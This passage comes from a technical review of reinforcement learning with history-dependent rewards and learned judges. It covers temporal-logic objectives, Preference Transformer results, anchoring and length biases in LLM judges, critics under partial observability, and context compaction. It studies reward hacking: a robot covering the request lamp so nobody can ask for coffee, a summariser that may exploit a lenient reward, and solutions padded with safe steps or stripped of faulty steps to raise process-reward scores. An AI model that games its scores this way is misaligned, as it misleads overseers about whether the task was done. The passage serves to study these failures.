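For δ = 0.1, that is about 1,600 samples if p is one in a thousand and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since the robot does not know p, no N fixed in advance is enough. When Yang and colleagues tested published algorithms on such an environment, the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell.

Safety formulas such as G ¬spill have the same problem. Alur and colleagues, who independently proved that these formulas have no PAC guarantee, note that a tiny error in an estimated probability can change which action looks best. If the robot repeats an action forever, it satisfies the formula when that action never causes a spill, but it is certain to fail eventually if the action causes a spill even once in a million steps.

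A deadline helps because it limits how much the robot's ignorance can lower its score. If the robot has only 100 pulls and p is one in a million, neither lever is likely to do anything, so choosing the wrong one hardly matters. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) generalize this idea in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*. A score is uniformly continuous if, for every ε > 0, there is a number of steps H such that any two histories that agree for the first H steps have scores within ε of each other. Every such score is PAC-learnable, and if a program can compute the score to any desired accuracy, learning needs only finite computation.

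Discounted reward machines meet the condition. With rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.01, H is 66 steps for a discount of 0.9 and 917 for 0.99. The 2023 paper also covers an LTL scheme with two discount factors and a variant of the logic whose operators expire at random. The formula G F goal, which requires visiting the goal infinitely often, does not meet the condition, because two histories can agree for a million steps and still differ on whether the agent keeps returning to the goal forever.

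A PAC guarantee applies to the score that the learner maximises, which may not match the formula. With a reward of 1 per visit and a discount of 0.9, a learner with this guarantee will reliably find a policy like A.

More recent work gives stronger guarantees in the limit. Le and colleagues showed in 2024 that a learner can eventually find an optimal policy for any LTL formula by solving a series of discounted problems with discount factors ever closer to 1. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) avoids rewards altogether for tasks of the form "reach a target". Learning to reach a target is also the central step in learning other LTL tasks. At stage k, the paper's algorithm assumes that every possible transition has probability at least 1/2ᵏ, and it halves its permitted error at each stage. With probability 1, there is a finite stage after which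 every policy it produces is optimal.

On standard benchmarks, optimal policies appeared quickly. But the stage at which they appear depends on the smallest transition probability and on the gap between the best policy and the next best. The learner knows neither, so it cannot tell when it has reached that stage, and a project with a fixed training budget still has no guarantee for such tasks. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) lists the 2021 result among the fundamental obstacles and suggests a discounted version of LTL as one way around it.

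### Satisfying the formula without doing the work

A policy can also score well by making the formula true without doing the intended task. G (request → F coffee) is true of every history in which nobody asks for coffee, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction. Suppose someone asks every ten steps, a delivery takes four, and each accepting transition gives a reward of 1. The robot earns nothing while a request is pending, so it earns 6 points every ten steps if it serves everyone and 10 if it covers the request lamp so that nobody can ask.

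The repaired rewards remove this advantage, since both robots satisfy the formula with certainty and so get the same score. But they give the learner no reason to prefer the robot that serves coffee, and covering a lamp may be easier to learn. The remaining fault is in the formula. Adding G F request, so that requests must keep coming, would reward a robot for causing them.

Bacchiani studies how to detect such cases after training. In one example from FrozenLake, a simulated grid with holes in the ice, the formula is

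F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G (act → F reset)

The last part of the formula requires every visit to a cell marked "act" to be followed by a visit to a cell marked "reset". Two eight-move paths reach the goal, satisfy the formula, and have the same return, but one visits both marked cells and the other avoids "act". To tell them apart, Bacchiani checks whether each path would still satisfy the formula if a reset were impossible, which turns the last part into G ¬act. The path that avoids "act" passes, so the reset requirement had no effect on it.

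Bacchiani's vacuity score is the share of a policy's successful runs that pass this test. If 80 of 100 successful runs never visit "act", the score is 0.8. To check whether the environment forced this score, Bacchiani compares it with the lowest score that any sufficiently successful policy could have. In the FrozenLake example, a policy could score 0 by taking the path through both cells.

Whether a high score from avoiding "act" is exploitation depends on what "act" means. Avoiding it is what the designer wants if "act" means breaking a vase and "reset" means cleaning up, but probably not if "act" is a customer's request. The formula is the same in both cases, so identifying exploitation requires a separate measure of the intended value.

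Bacchiani proves that weakening a requirement, retraining and comparing the policies can fail to show whether the requirement influenced training, because the same policy can be perfect under both formulas. The path that avoids "act" is optimal with or without the reset requirement, so a learner might choose it both times, or switch paths only because of how it breaks ties. When Bacchiani instead compared two independent objectives, the effect of the training formula did show up.

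## When do learned judges score the history instead of the state?

The designer of a reward machine or temporal-logic formula chooses which past events affect the score, but nobody explicitly makes that choice for a learned evaluator. Its scores can depend on the past because of the input it receives, how its network combines the steps, what it keeps from earlier judgments, or whose ratings it was trained to imitate.

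### Four sources of history dependence

The most obvious source of history dependence is an input that includes past steps. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares judges' verdicts with human labels on 931 runs by agents that operate a phone. The judges read each run as a long series of screenshots and actions. Process reward models and judges of robot videos also take past steps as input. This lets a score depend on history but does not guarantee that it will, since a judge could read forty screenshots and base its verdict on the last one.

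A reward model's architecture can also make its scores depend on earlier events. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) describes a reward model that computes the reward for each step from all the steps before it and gives some steps more weight than others.

A judge can carry information over from earlier judgments. In many pipelines, one language model revises a draft until another accepts it, and the previous score stays in the judge's prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany et al., 2026) measured how such a score affects the next one.

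Finally, an evaluator that learns from human ratings can pick up people's sensitivity to order. Psychologists have found that people who look back on an experience rate it largely by its most intense moment and its end, a pattern called the peak-end rule. Suppose the five parts of a robot video deserve 9, 5, 5, 5 and 1 points, and another video has the same parts in reverse. Both add up to 25, but a viewer who averages the peak and the end gives the first video 5 and the second 9. In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on the choices of about 100 crowdworkers, who compared short clips of simulated robots and other agents. If the workers followed the peak-end rule, a model that predicts their choices well must also score clips largely by their peak and end.

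One evaluator can have several of these sources of history dependence. The Preference Transformer, for example, takes whole segments of behaviour as input and also learns from human choices.

### How the Preference Transformer works

In preference-based reinforcement learning, people compare two segments of behaviour, A and B, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The usual model adds up a reward for each step,

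R = r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_H, a_H)

where H is the number of steps in the segment, and turns the two totals into a probability:

P(B preferred to A) = exp(R_B) / [exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)]

If A has a total of 2 and B a total of 3, the model predicts that people will choose B 73% of the time. Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula assumes that the reward is Markovian and that every step counts equally. Reordering the same state-action pairs therefore doesn't change the total, so the model cannot represent the peak-end rule.

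Kim and colleagues replace the total with a weighted sum:

R = w₁r̂₁ + w₂r̂₂ + … + w_H r̂_H

Here r̂ₜ depends on all states and actions from the start of the segment up to step t. The weight wₜ depends on the whole segment, including later steps. The network computes both in four stages:

1. It turns each state and each action into a vector and adds information about the time step.
2. A causal transformer, the type of network behind most language models, combines these vectors. Its output for step t uses steps 1 to t but nothing later.
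3. From each output, a final attention layer computes a query vector qₜ, a key vector kₜ and the reward r̂ₜ.
4. The layer compares each query with all H keys and converts the results into positive weights that add up to 1. Averaging these weights over all queries gives

wₜ = (1/H) Σᵢ softmaxₜ(qᵢ·k₁, …, qᵢ·k_H)

Softmax converts the comparisons into weights. Suppose a robot walks normally for two steps and flips over in the third, with rewards of 0.5, 0.5 and −2. With equal weights, the segment scores −0.33. If the flip gets a weight of 0.8 and the other steps 0.1 each, it scores −1.5. In a maze task, the learned weights rose sharply at events such as the robot flipping over or making the turn that led to the goal.

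The weights only help to fit the human choices. When Kim and colleagues trained a policy, the reward was r̂ₜ alone, computed from the latest H steps. In their main experiments, the policy and the estimates of future reward still depended only on the current state. In *Inverse Preference Learning*, Hejna and Sadigh (2023) call this combination "theoretically inconsistent". Like the coffee robot without a record of requests, the learner lacks the history that its reward depends on.

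### Results with human preferences

The experiments used fixed datasets of recorded behaviour. The researchers themselves compared between 100 and 1,000 pairs of segments per task, trained a reward model on their choices, and then trained a policy with implicit Q-learning (IQL), an algorithm for learning from recorded data. The table shows the average over four tasks for each group. In the first two groups, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. For the robot arm, the numbers are success rates in percent.

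| Tasks | Benchmark's own reward | Markovian reward model | Recurrent reward model | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze (a four-legged robot in a maze) | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopping and walking | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The Preference Transformer came closest to the benchmark's own reward in every group. Most of its advantage in hopping and walking came from one task, where a one-legged robot learned to hop from data of mixed quality. On that task, the Preference Transformer scored 84.5 and the Markovian model scored 11.6. In the two walking tasks, the models scored within two points of each other.

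A double backflip gives clearer evidence that history mattered. After 300 human comparisons, the one-legged robot learned to flip twice in each jump when trained with the Preference Transformer, but not with a Markovian reward. The robot can be in the same mid-air position in its first rotation as in its second, so the reward model needs the history to distinguish the two.

Higher scores alone are weaker evidence of history dependence. The Preference Transformer also did well when a program made the choices by adding up a Markovian reward, which does not depend on history. Kim and colleagues suggest that access to the past helped it produce rewards that are easier to learn from.

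### Did the advantage hold?

Hejna and Sadigh tuned the Markovian model more carefully and trained it on random subsections of the human-labelled segments. Its average score on the eight tasks outside AntMaze was 83.7, up from the 67.6 that Kim and colleagues had reported. The Preference Transformer averaged 79.2. The Markovian model outscored it on five of the eight tasks, although scores varied widely between runs.

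Other researchers have compared the two kinds of model on the same tasks. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a newer transformer that first processes states and actions separately. The next table shows two tasks that recur in these studies, always with IQL as the learning algorithm.

| Study | Hopping, mixed data: Markovian | Hopping, mixed data: transformer | Large maze: Markovian | Large maze: transformer |
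|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 2023 | 11.6 | 84.5 | 24.3 | 42.4 |
| Hejna and Sadigh, 2023 | 70.2 | 84.5 (from Kim and colleagues) | not tested | not tested |
| Yuan and colleagues, 2024 | 87.1 | 22.7 | 49.9 | 44.6 |
| Yuan and colleagues, 2026 | 27.5 | 78.6 | 6.4 | 36.8 |

The studies in the last two rows took their labels from the same crowdsourced collection but rank the models in opposite order. The transformers differ between the studies, but the results for the Markovian models also differ, by about 60 points in hopping and 43 in the maze. Training details evidently matter at least as much as whether the model can use the past.

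Which reward model scores higher also depends on the learning algorithm. In *Uni-RLHF*, the two reward models averaged 55.9 and 56.1 across six maze tasks with IQL. With conservative Q-learning, the transformer averaged 50.1 and the other model 37.1. *Diffusion Classifier-Driven Reward for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeated some of these comparisons with labels generated by a program. In one walking task, the transformer scored 62 and the other model 46 with conservative Q-learning, but with a third algorithm the transformer scored 37 and the other model 86.

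D4RL, the benchmark that contains the maze, hopping and walking tasks, may be part of the problem. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that policies can do well on it even with wrong rewards, and therefore uses newly recorded data for simulated robot arms. With 500 comparisons made by a program, the Preference Transformer raised the success rate for pulling a lever from 51% to 82% but lowered it for sweeping from 80% to 43%. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also found gains on some robot-arm tasks and losses on others. In *PrefMoE*, the transformers led on most tasks but not on closing a window, a task with a fixed sequence of movements on which the human raters hardly disagreed.

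The history-dependent model therefore did better in some settings but not all. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, offer a reason why Markovian models often do well even though people do not just add up rewards. In 2022, Knox and colleagues found that regret, which measures how far behaviour falls short of the best possible, fits human choices better than summed reward.

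Suppose a robot loses 1 point for each step until it reaches its goal. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both segments total −2, so the usual model treats them as equal. But the first has a regret of 0 and the second has a regret of 4, because the robot wastes two steps and needs two more to undo them. People would presumably prefer the first.

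Regret is also a sum over steps, and each term depends only on the current state and action, so a Markovian reward model can learn it. Knox and colleagues prove that if the model learned it exactly, a policy trained on that model would still be optimal for the original task, although errors in the learned model can weaken this guarantee. Kim and colleagues attribute part of their method's better performance in AntMaze to the need to know which way the robot is heading, but a single step shows that if the state includes the robot's velocity.

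### Changing only the past

A more direct way to detect history dependence is to hold the present output fixed and change only what came before it. Take an output y and two histories, h and h′, that lead to the same current state. Since judges can give different scores to the same input, score each combination many times and compare the averages:

Δ = average score of y after h′ − average score of y after h

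For a Markovian score, Δ is zero apart from sampling noise. Under the coffee robot's original scoring rule, the same delivery scores 1 after a request and −0.2 without one, so Δ = 1 − (−0.2) = 1.2.

That dependence is legitimate, because the delivery is worth more to the office after a request. A dependence is spurious if the past changes the score but not the intended value. The test can't distinguish the two without a separate measurement of the intended value. Counting rotations in a double backflip is legitimate. The peak-end rule could be legitimate or spurious, depending on the goal. The order of good and bad days matters if a travel company wants customers to remember their holidays fondly, but not if it wants them to enjoy as many days as possible.

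Kapetanovic and colleagues ran this test on language-model judges with a past that should not matter. They prepared one text for each of 20 tasks in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. Each judge scored the same texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance, under three conditions:

- In the baseline condition, the prompt contained the task, the text and the scoring guide.
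- In the revision condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision.
- In the anchored condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and added an attempt number and a previous score.

The previous score was a random number below 3.99, so it carried no information about the text, but the judges were not told this. The researchers made 100 calls for each combination of judge, task, condition and randomness setting, and obtained 185,271 valid scores. The table compares the anchored condition with the baseline.

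| Judge | Change in average score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to −0.00 | −5.7 |
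| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to −0.00 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores in the anchored condition, though for two of them the interval only just excludes zero. The two increases in acceptance could be due to chance. Llama-3.2-3B's scores shifted most relative to their spread, by 0.71 standard deviations. The effect was weakest in code review, where scores fell by 0.05 on average, compared with about 0.3 in the other three categories. All eight judges are older than the leading models of late 2026, and the researchers do not claim that the result applies to other models.

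On one creative-writing text, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 5.00 in the baseline, 4.80 in the revision condition and 4.36 in the anchored condition. The probability that its score would begin with a 4 instead of a 5 rose from 7% to almost 100% whether the random previous score was 1.0 or 3.9, so the size of that score made little difference to this probability. The researchers chose this text because it showed a strong effect, and only one of three other models showed part of the same pattern.

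Kapetanovic and colleagues caution that the experiment does not isolate the effect of the previous score. The anchored prompt also contains an attempt number and arranges the information differently, so some of the change may come from these differences. They say that separating the effects would require a prompt with the same layout and an irrelevant number. A genuine low score from an earlier judge would be some evidence that a text is weak, so the judges' behaviour is not clearly irrational. But the previous scores shown for these texts were not such evidence, and a pipeline that treats the second judgment as independent would count part of the first one twice.

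The same researchers found a similar effect on real data from a system that checks whether messages comply with a campaign's rules. An older classifier had labelled 222 messages wrongly. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these when it saw only the message and its context, but 11.3% when it also saw the wrong label presented as an earlier judgment. Of 167 other messages that GPT-4.1 labelled correctly on its own, it changed its answer to a wrong label on 17 when the prompt presented that label as the earlier judgment.

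Telling the judge to ignore the earlier judgment gave mixed results. In the compliance task, such a warning removed the average loss of accuracy. On a summarisation text, the score dropped by 0.43 without the warning and 0.46 with it. Asking the judge to reason step by step increased the drop to 0.63. The safest remedy is to leave irrelevant earlier scores out of the prompt.

### Longer trajectories

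Length is another feature of the past that can change a score. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for spoken conversations with several turns, reports a 17.3% preference for longer responses among language-model judges and a 12.9% preference among people. Some of this preference may be legitimate, since a longer response can contain more useful information.

To remove that ambiguity, *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) proposes adding redundant steps to an agent's correct run and asking a judge to choose between the original and the padded version. The trajectory-length bias is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the padded run. KC reports results only for written answers padded with repeated sentences, not for agent runs. One small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, preferred the padded answer in 7.5% of comparisons in English and 25% in Hindi, with ten original answers per language.

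When judges grade runs one at a time, length can have the opposite effect. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of how often three judges recognised successful runs in AgentRewardBench, a collection of expert-labelled web-agent runs.

| Judge | Shortest third of runs | Longest third of runs |
|---|---|---|
| AER | 84% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88% | 48% |

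On long runs, all three judges missed more than half of the successes. An agent that takes longer routes can therefore look much worse than it is. The paper notes that these figures do not show that length alone causes the decline. Long runs may involve harder tasks or more confusing records, and the longest group includes runs that reached the step limit. Padding successful runs without changing their outcomes would help separate these explanations.

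*Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) also finds that judges become less accurate as trajectories grow longer, especially when they compare two full trajectories at once. The judges often failed to penalise a safety violation at the end of a trajectory when it followed a series of helpful and harmless turns. The earlier turns do not make the violation any less serious, so this dependence on the past is spurious.

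Judges can also give too little weight to the past. When a user changed a request partway through, weak judges often rewarded the agent for completing the original plan. Suppose a user asks for a flight to Rome, then changes the destination to Milan, and the agent books Rome. A judge that gives this booking the same score with or without the change would have a Δ of zero in the fixed-output test, but it would be ignoring the event that makes the booking wrong.

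## What happens when the learner cannot see the history behind its score?

In the flight example, a good judge gives a failing score to an agent that books Rome after the user has switched to Milan. But the agent cannot learn the right behaviour from that score if it has no record of the switch when it books. This can look like exploitation because the agent keeps doing something nobody wants, but the score is accurate and the problem is in the learner.

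Missing history can affect the policy, which chooses the actions, or the critic, which estimates future reward. Many algorithms use the critic's estimates to update the policy.

### How a critic's error reaches the policy

Actor-critic methods train a policy and a critic together. After taking action a in history h, they change the policy's parameters θ in proportion to

Q(h, a) ∇θ log π(a; h)

The gradient ∇θ log π(a; h) is the direction of change in θ that makes action a more likely in history h, and Q(h, a) is the expected return after taking that action. The learner has no access to Q, so it uses the critic's estimate.

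Suppose the coffee robot's policy remembers whether there was a request, but its critic receives only the state at the desk. At first, the robot hands over the cup half the time, with or without a request. Scores of 1 and −0.2 are equally common among its deliveries, so the critic values a delivery at 0.4. It correctly values taking the cup back at 0. If the policy has a separate logistic parameter for each history, the expected update at this point is a quarter of the difference between the two actions' values.

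| History | True value of a delivery | Critic's estimate | Error | Correct update | Actual update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| No request | −0.2 | 0.4 | +0.6 | −0.05 | +0.10 |

The errors of 0.6 make the update too small after a request and give it the wrong sign when there was no request. Because the two updates are equal, the policy keeps treating the histories alike and the critic's estimate stays at 0.4. The robot learns to always hand over the cup, which has a value of 0.4 instead of 0.5, although its policy had the information it needed.

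Many algorithms replace Q with a mixture of observed reward and estimate,

δ = r + γV̂(next state) − V̂(current state)

where V̂ is the critic's estimate of a state's value. The robot's last step has no next state, so the update there uses the real score and is correct on average. The critic's error now affects earlier steps instead. Suppose the lamp is around a corner, and checking it costs 0.05. A robot that checks can expect 0.5 at the desk and one that does not can expect 0.4, so checking is worth the cost. But the critic gives the desk the same value in both cases. The only difference left in δ is the cost, so the robot learns not to check.

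A better critic does not help if the policy has no record of the request. The critic correctly values deliveries at 1 and −0.2, but both values update the same parameter, so the average update is still +0.10. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) notes that a policy that uses only its latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than one that uses the history.

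In all these cases the robot's score still matches its value to the office, so none of them is exploitation.

### Critics that receive the state, the history or both

Robots and game-playing agents often train in a simulator, where the critic can receive information that the policy will not have later. Baisero and Amato (2022), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, study policies that act on their history of observations and actions, and compare three kinds of critic:

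- A history critic, V(h), receives the same history as the policy.
- A state critic, V(s), receives only the simulator's true state, which the policy cannot observe.
- A history-state critic, V(h, s), receives both.

A state critic can misjudge the expected return, even though the true state and the action determine the reward in this setting. The return also depends on what the policy will do next, which depends on the policy's history. In the lamp example, the critic could receive the position of every object in the office and still have no information about whether the robot had looked at the lamp.

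Baisero and Amato prove that estimating returns with V(s), a value that depends only on the true state, can bias the policy gradient, the average direction of the updates. Two histories can imply the same probabilities for the true state, yet lead the policy to act differently and earn different returns. The average of V(s) over the possible states is the same for both histories, so it cannot equal both returns.

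They also show that V(s) may have no fixed value. Computing it requires the probability of each history given the state, and that probability depends on the time step, which the critic does not receive. The critic's target therefore shifts with the latest training data. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, later repaired the definition by weighting time steps according to the discount factor, but the bias remained.

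The history-state critic avoids both problems. The history determines how the agent will behave and the state determines how the environment will respond, so

V(h) = average of V(h, s) over the states possible after h

Using V(h, s) therefore leaves the policy gradient unchanged on average. A state critic is also unbiased if every observation reveals the full state and the policy needs no memory, for example when a camera shows a robot's entire workspace.

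It is less obvious why adding the state should help, since V(h) is already what the policy gradient requires. Baisero and Amato conjecture that the state acts as a ready-made feature, so the critic does not have to extract the same information from a long history.

They tested the critics on eight navigation tasks, with 20 runs per method. In Heaven-Hell, the agent comes to a fork between heaven and hell, and can learn which side is which only by visiting a priest first. In Memory-Four-Rooms, the colour of a beacon identifies the right exit.

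| Task | History critic | State critic | History-state critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaven-Hell (two versions) | failed | failed | solved the task |
| Shopping (two versions) | learned | slowly reached a worse policy | learned faster or better than both others |
| Car-Flag | failed | did well | matched the state critic |
| Cleaner | learned | became unstable and collapsed | matched the history critic |
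| Memory-Four-Rooms (two versions) | learned | failed | matched the history critic |

Baisero and Amato also tracked the critics' estimates at the fork in Heaven-Hell. The state critic necessarily gave the same value whether or not the agent had visited the priest. The history-state critic gave a higher value if it had, which rewards the agent for visiting the priest.

### More information adds variance

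A critic with more information can make the updates noisier. Lyu and colleagues study this in teams, where each agent acts on its own history but a central critic may receive everyone's. In one of their examples, two agents make breakfast. Cereal with milk earns 3, pickles with vodka earns 1, and the other combinations earn nothing. If the partner picks a drink at random, a critic that receives only the first agent's action values cereal at 1.5. A critic that also receives the drink values it at 3 or 0. The average is still 1.5, but the partner's choice, which the first agent cannot observe, now gives the updates a variance of 2.25. The coffee robot has the same problem when its critic has a record of requests and the robot does not, because its updates vary with the values 1 and −0.2.

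Lyu and colleagues prove that a history-state critic is unbiased in teams too but adds variance, while a state critic's bias has no upper limit. These results assume that the critics are already accurate. In practice, extra information can make a critic easier to train, which may outweigh the added variance. Lyu and colleagues consider the history-state critic a good compromise in most cases and advise against state critics when agents must gather information.

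They found no significant differences between critics on most of the popular benchmarks they tried. They attribute this partly to many of the benchmarks hiding little from the agents. Success on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a state critic will work with a judge that scores long histories.

### Evaluators with a hidden internal state

The relevant memory may also be inside the evaluator. A person who reads something confusing near the start of an answer may judge the rest more harshly. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) models this with an internal state u that depends on the trajectory so far. The reward depends on the current state, the action and u, but the learner receives only noisy feedback, such as a thumbs up or down. A reward machine is a special case in which u is the machine state.

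For a learner whose policy has no memory, total regret (the shortfall from the best policy) can provably grow linearly with the number of episodes. The coffee robot that always hands over the cup loses 0.1 points per round, or 1,000 points over 10,000 rounds.

One solution is to treat the whole trajectory as the state. But with 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, there are up to 40²⁰ trajectories, or about 10³². Learning separately what happens after each one is wasteful, because only the reward depends on the history. The next state depends only on the current state and action, and there are 40 such pairs.

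Kausik and colleagues' two algorithms, POR-UCRL and POR-UCBVI, use this fact. They estimate the transitions from the state-action pairs and separately fit a reward function to the histories. POR-UCRL then follows the policy with the highest value under any model that still fits the data, while POR-UCBVI adds a bonus for uncertainty. Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret of POR-UCRL after T episodes is at most proportional to

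(pS√(HA) + Σ √(d_E d_C)) √T

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the number of steps, and p is the number of steps with feedback. The sum runs over those p steps. d_E and d_C measure how varied the possible reward functions are. In the example with 20 steps and feedback only at the end, the first term is about 89. It would grow exponentially with H if the learner used the trajectory as the state.

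The second term can still be exponential if the evaluator might reward almost any pattern. Kausik and colleagues illustrate this with a combination lock that clicks when all the digits so far are correct, though the click is sometimes too faint to hear. A lock with five dials of ten digits each has 100,000 combinations. If every click were audible, someone who listened after setting each dial would need at most 50 attempts. POR-UCRL and POR-UCBVI do not use this shortcut because they learn the rewards for each step separately.

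The existing algorithm GOLF does better here, even though it treats the whole history as the state, because it links the value estimates of successive steps. Kausik and colleagues prove that the measure of difficulty in its regret bound falls from roughly Aᴴ to A, or from 100,000 to 10 for this lock. But this gain depends on feedback after every dial. If the lock clicks only at the end, every algorithm's regret is at least on the order of √(AᴴT).

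These guarantees assume that u is a fixed but unknown function of the trajectory that the learner observes, so they do not cover a judge whose scores also depend on submissions the learner never saw.

### Learning what to remember

Instead of storing the whole history, a learner can maintain a short summary and learn what to put in it. Kar and colleagues treat each update of the summary as a kind of action. At step t, the learner draws a new summary Sₜ based on the previous summary, the last action and the new observation, then chooses an action Aₜ based on Sₜ alone. They prove that the policy gradient is the expected value of

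Σₜ Rₜ [ ∇ log ν(Sₜ | Sₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, Oₜ) + ∇ log φ(Aₜ | Sₜ) ]

where Rₜ is the total reward from step t to the end, ν is the rule for updating the summary, and φ is the rule for choosing actions. Suppose the coffee robot has one bit of memory. If it writes a 1 while the lamp is on, hands over the cup and earns a point, the update makes it more likely to do both again.

The method uses observed rewards and no critic, so a critic's errors cannot bias it. However, updates based on single episodes are noisy. A critic would reduce the noise but would have to estimate values for entire histories. Kar and colleagues leave an efficient way of doing this to future work.

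The method provably converges to a point where the gradient is zero, which is not necessarily the best policy. For example, a coffee robot whose actions ignore its memory gets no signal about what to write there. If what it writes is also unrelated to the lamp, it gets no signal to start using its memory.

The method had the best median result on all five tasks, with ten runs on each. The tasks included a maze with ambiguous locations, a machine with hidden wear, and balancing a pole without observing its position. The two baselines instead learned summaries that predict future observations. The results suggest that training a summary directly for reward can work better, but the tasks were small and some learning curves fluctuated widely.

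### When a language agent summarises its own past

Context compaction raises the same problem for language agents, since the reward still covers the whole trajectory. In *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026), the agent continues after compaction with only the instructions, its own summary and the most recent interaction. If the summary omits the switch from Rome to Milan, the agent can have the same context after two conversations that call for different bookings.

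The usual approach is to train both the summaries and the actions on the final reward. That reward says little about any particular summary, because many later steps also affect the outcome. RECAP adds the principle that a summary should not change what the agent does next. After each compaction, it compares the probabilities that the model assigns to its next tokens given the summary with those it assigns given the context before compaction. The comparison trains the agent in two ways:

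1. The summary earns a higher reward the smaller the total difference.
2. Each token of the agent's later actions receives an extra training signal, log [π(token | original context) / π(token | summary)]. A token with a probability of 0.6 given the original context but 0.3 given the summary gets +0.69, so it becomes more likely.

Jiang and colleagues tested RECAP with Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on search questions from BrowseComp-Plus and software problems from SWE-bench Verified. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over four evaluation runs.

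| Training | Context limit | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training, with compaction | 32K tokens | 40.7 | 45.8 |
| Task reward only, with compaction | 32K tokens | 58.2 | 46.8 |
| RECAP, with compaction | 32K tokens | 62.8 | 51.1 |
| Task reward only, without compaction | 128K tokens | 63.8 | 55.5 |

RECAP recovered most of the performance lost to compaction on the search questions and about half on the software problems. The search result is less certain, since its standard deviation across evaluation runs was 3.9 points. Rewarding the summaries without training the later actions lowered the search result to 56.7%. Training only the later actions gave 60.3%, so the agent also had to learn to work from a summary.

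Preserving behaviour is a stricter requirement than preserving success. Chittepu and colleagues only require their compact states to preserve success. They prove that for tasks that end in success or failure, the loss of success is never greater than the total change in behaviour. Their weaker requirement allows shorter states, but how much shorter depends on the task. In ALFWorld, the reduction was largest for moving one object but only 7% for moving two.

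*MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate summariser for an agent that stays fixed. During training, another model receives information that the summariser lacks, such as the correct answers to questions about a paper. It rewards a summary for making those answers more probable and for following from the previous summary and the new text, which discourages the summariser from making things up. Jeong and colleagues call this model a critic, but it acts as a learned evaluator because its output is part of the reward. They phase it out midway through training, so later updates depend only on the task reward.

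In one test, the summariser read scientific papers 500 tokens at a time and could keep only 500 tokens of notes. The agent then answered multiple-choice questions from the notes, with a penalty for wrong guesses. It scored 31.3% with an untrained summariser, 54.4% after training on the task reward alone, and 66.4% with MaxIM. On questions about details from early in the paper, MaxIM scored 48.6% and task-only training scored 32.2%.

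RECAP and MaxIM both measure task success, not exploitation, but one MaxIM result shows that a high score need not mean a better outcome for the user. In conversations with a simulated user, the task reward depended on how accurately the final summary described the user's goals and preferences. Training on this reward alone scored 8.79 out of 10, close to MaxIM's 9.00. Yet GPT-4.1 rated user satisfaction 0.30 points lower than with no summary at all, while it rated satisfaction with MaxIM 0.05 points higher. Jeong and colleagues explain that the reward tolerated errors in earlier summaries, which misled the assistant during the conversation. They did not test whether the summariser had learned to exploit this tolerance, and the satisfaction ratings came from a language-model judge.

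## How do learners exploit scores that are combined over steps?

A language model solving a maths problem can see every step it has written, so a fuller record of the past would not help it. It can still learn to raise its score without solving the problem. A process reward model is a learned evaluator that scores each step of a solution given the steps before it. Training needs a single number to maximise, so which exploit works depends on how developers combine the step scores.

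Suppose a solution has three steps, and the last gets a low score because it contains an error.

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 | 1.9 | 0.63 | 0.2 |
| Two safe steps added | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 | 3.7 | 0.74 | 0.2 |
| Faulty step left out | 0.9, 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.85 | 0.8 |

Adding safe steps, such as restatements of the problem, nearly doubles the sum and raises the mean but leaves the minimum unchanged. Leaving out the faulty step lowers the sum but raises the mean and quadruples the minimum. Neither change brings the solution closer to a correct answer.

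### Summed scores and thinking without solving

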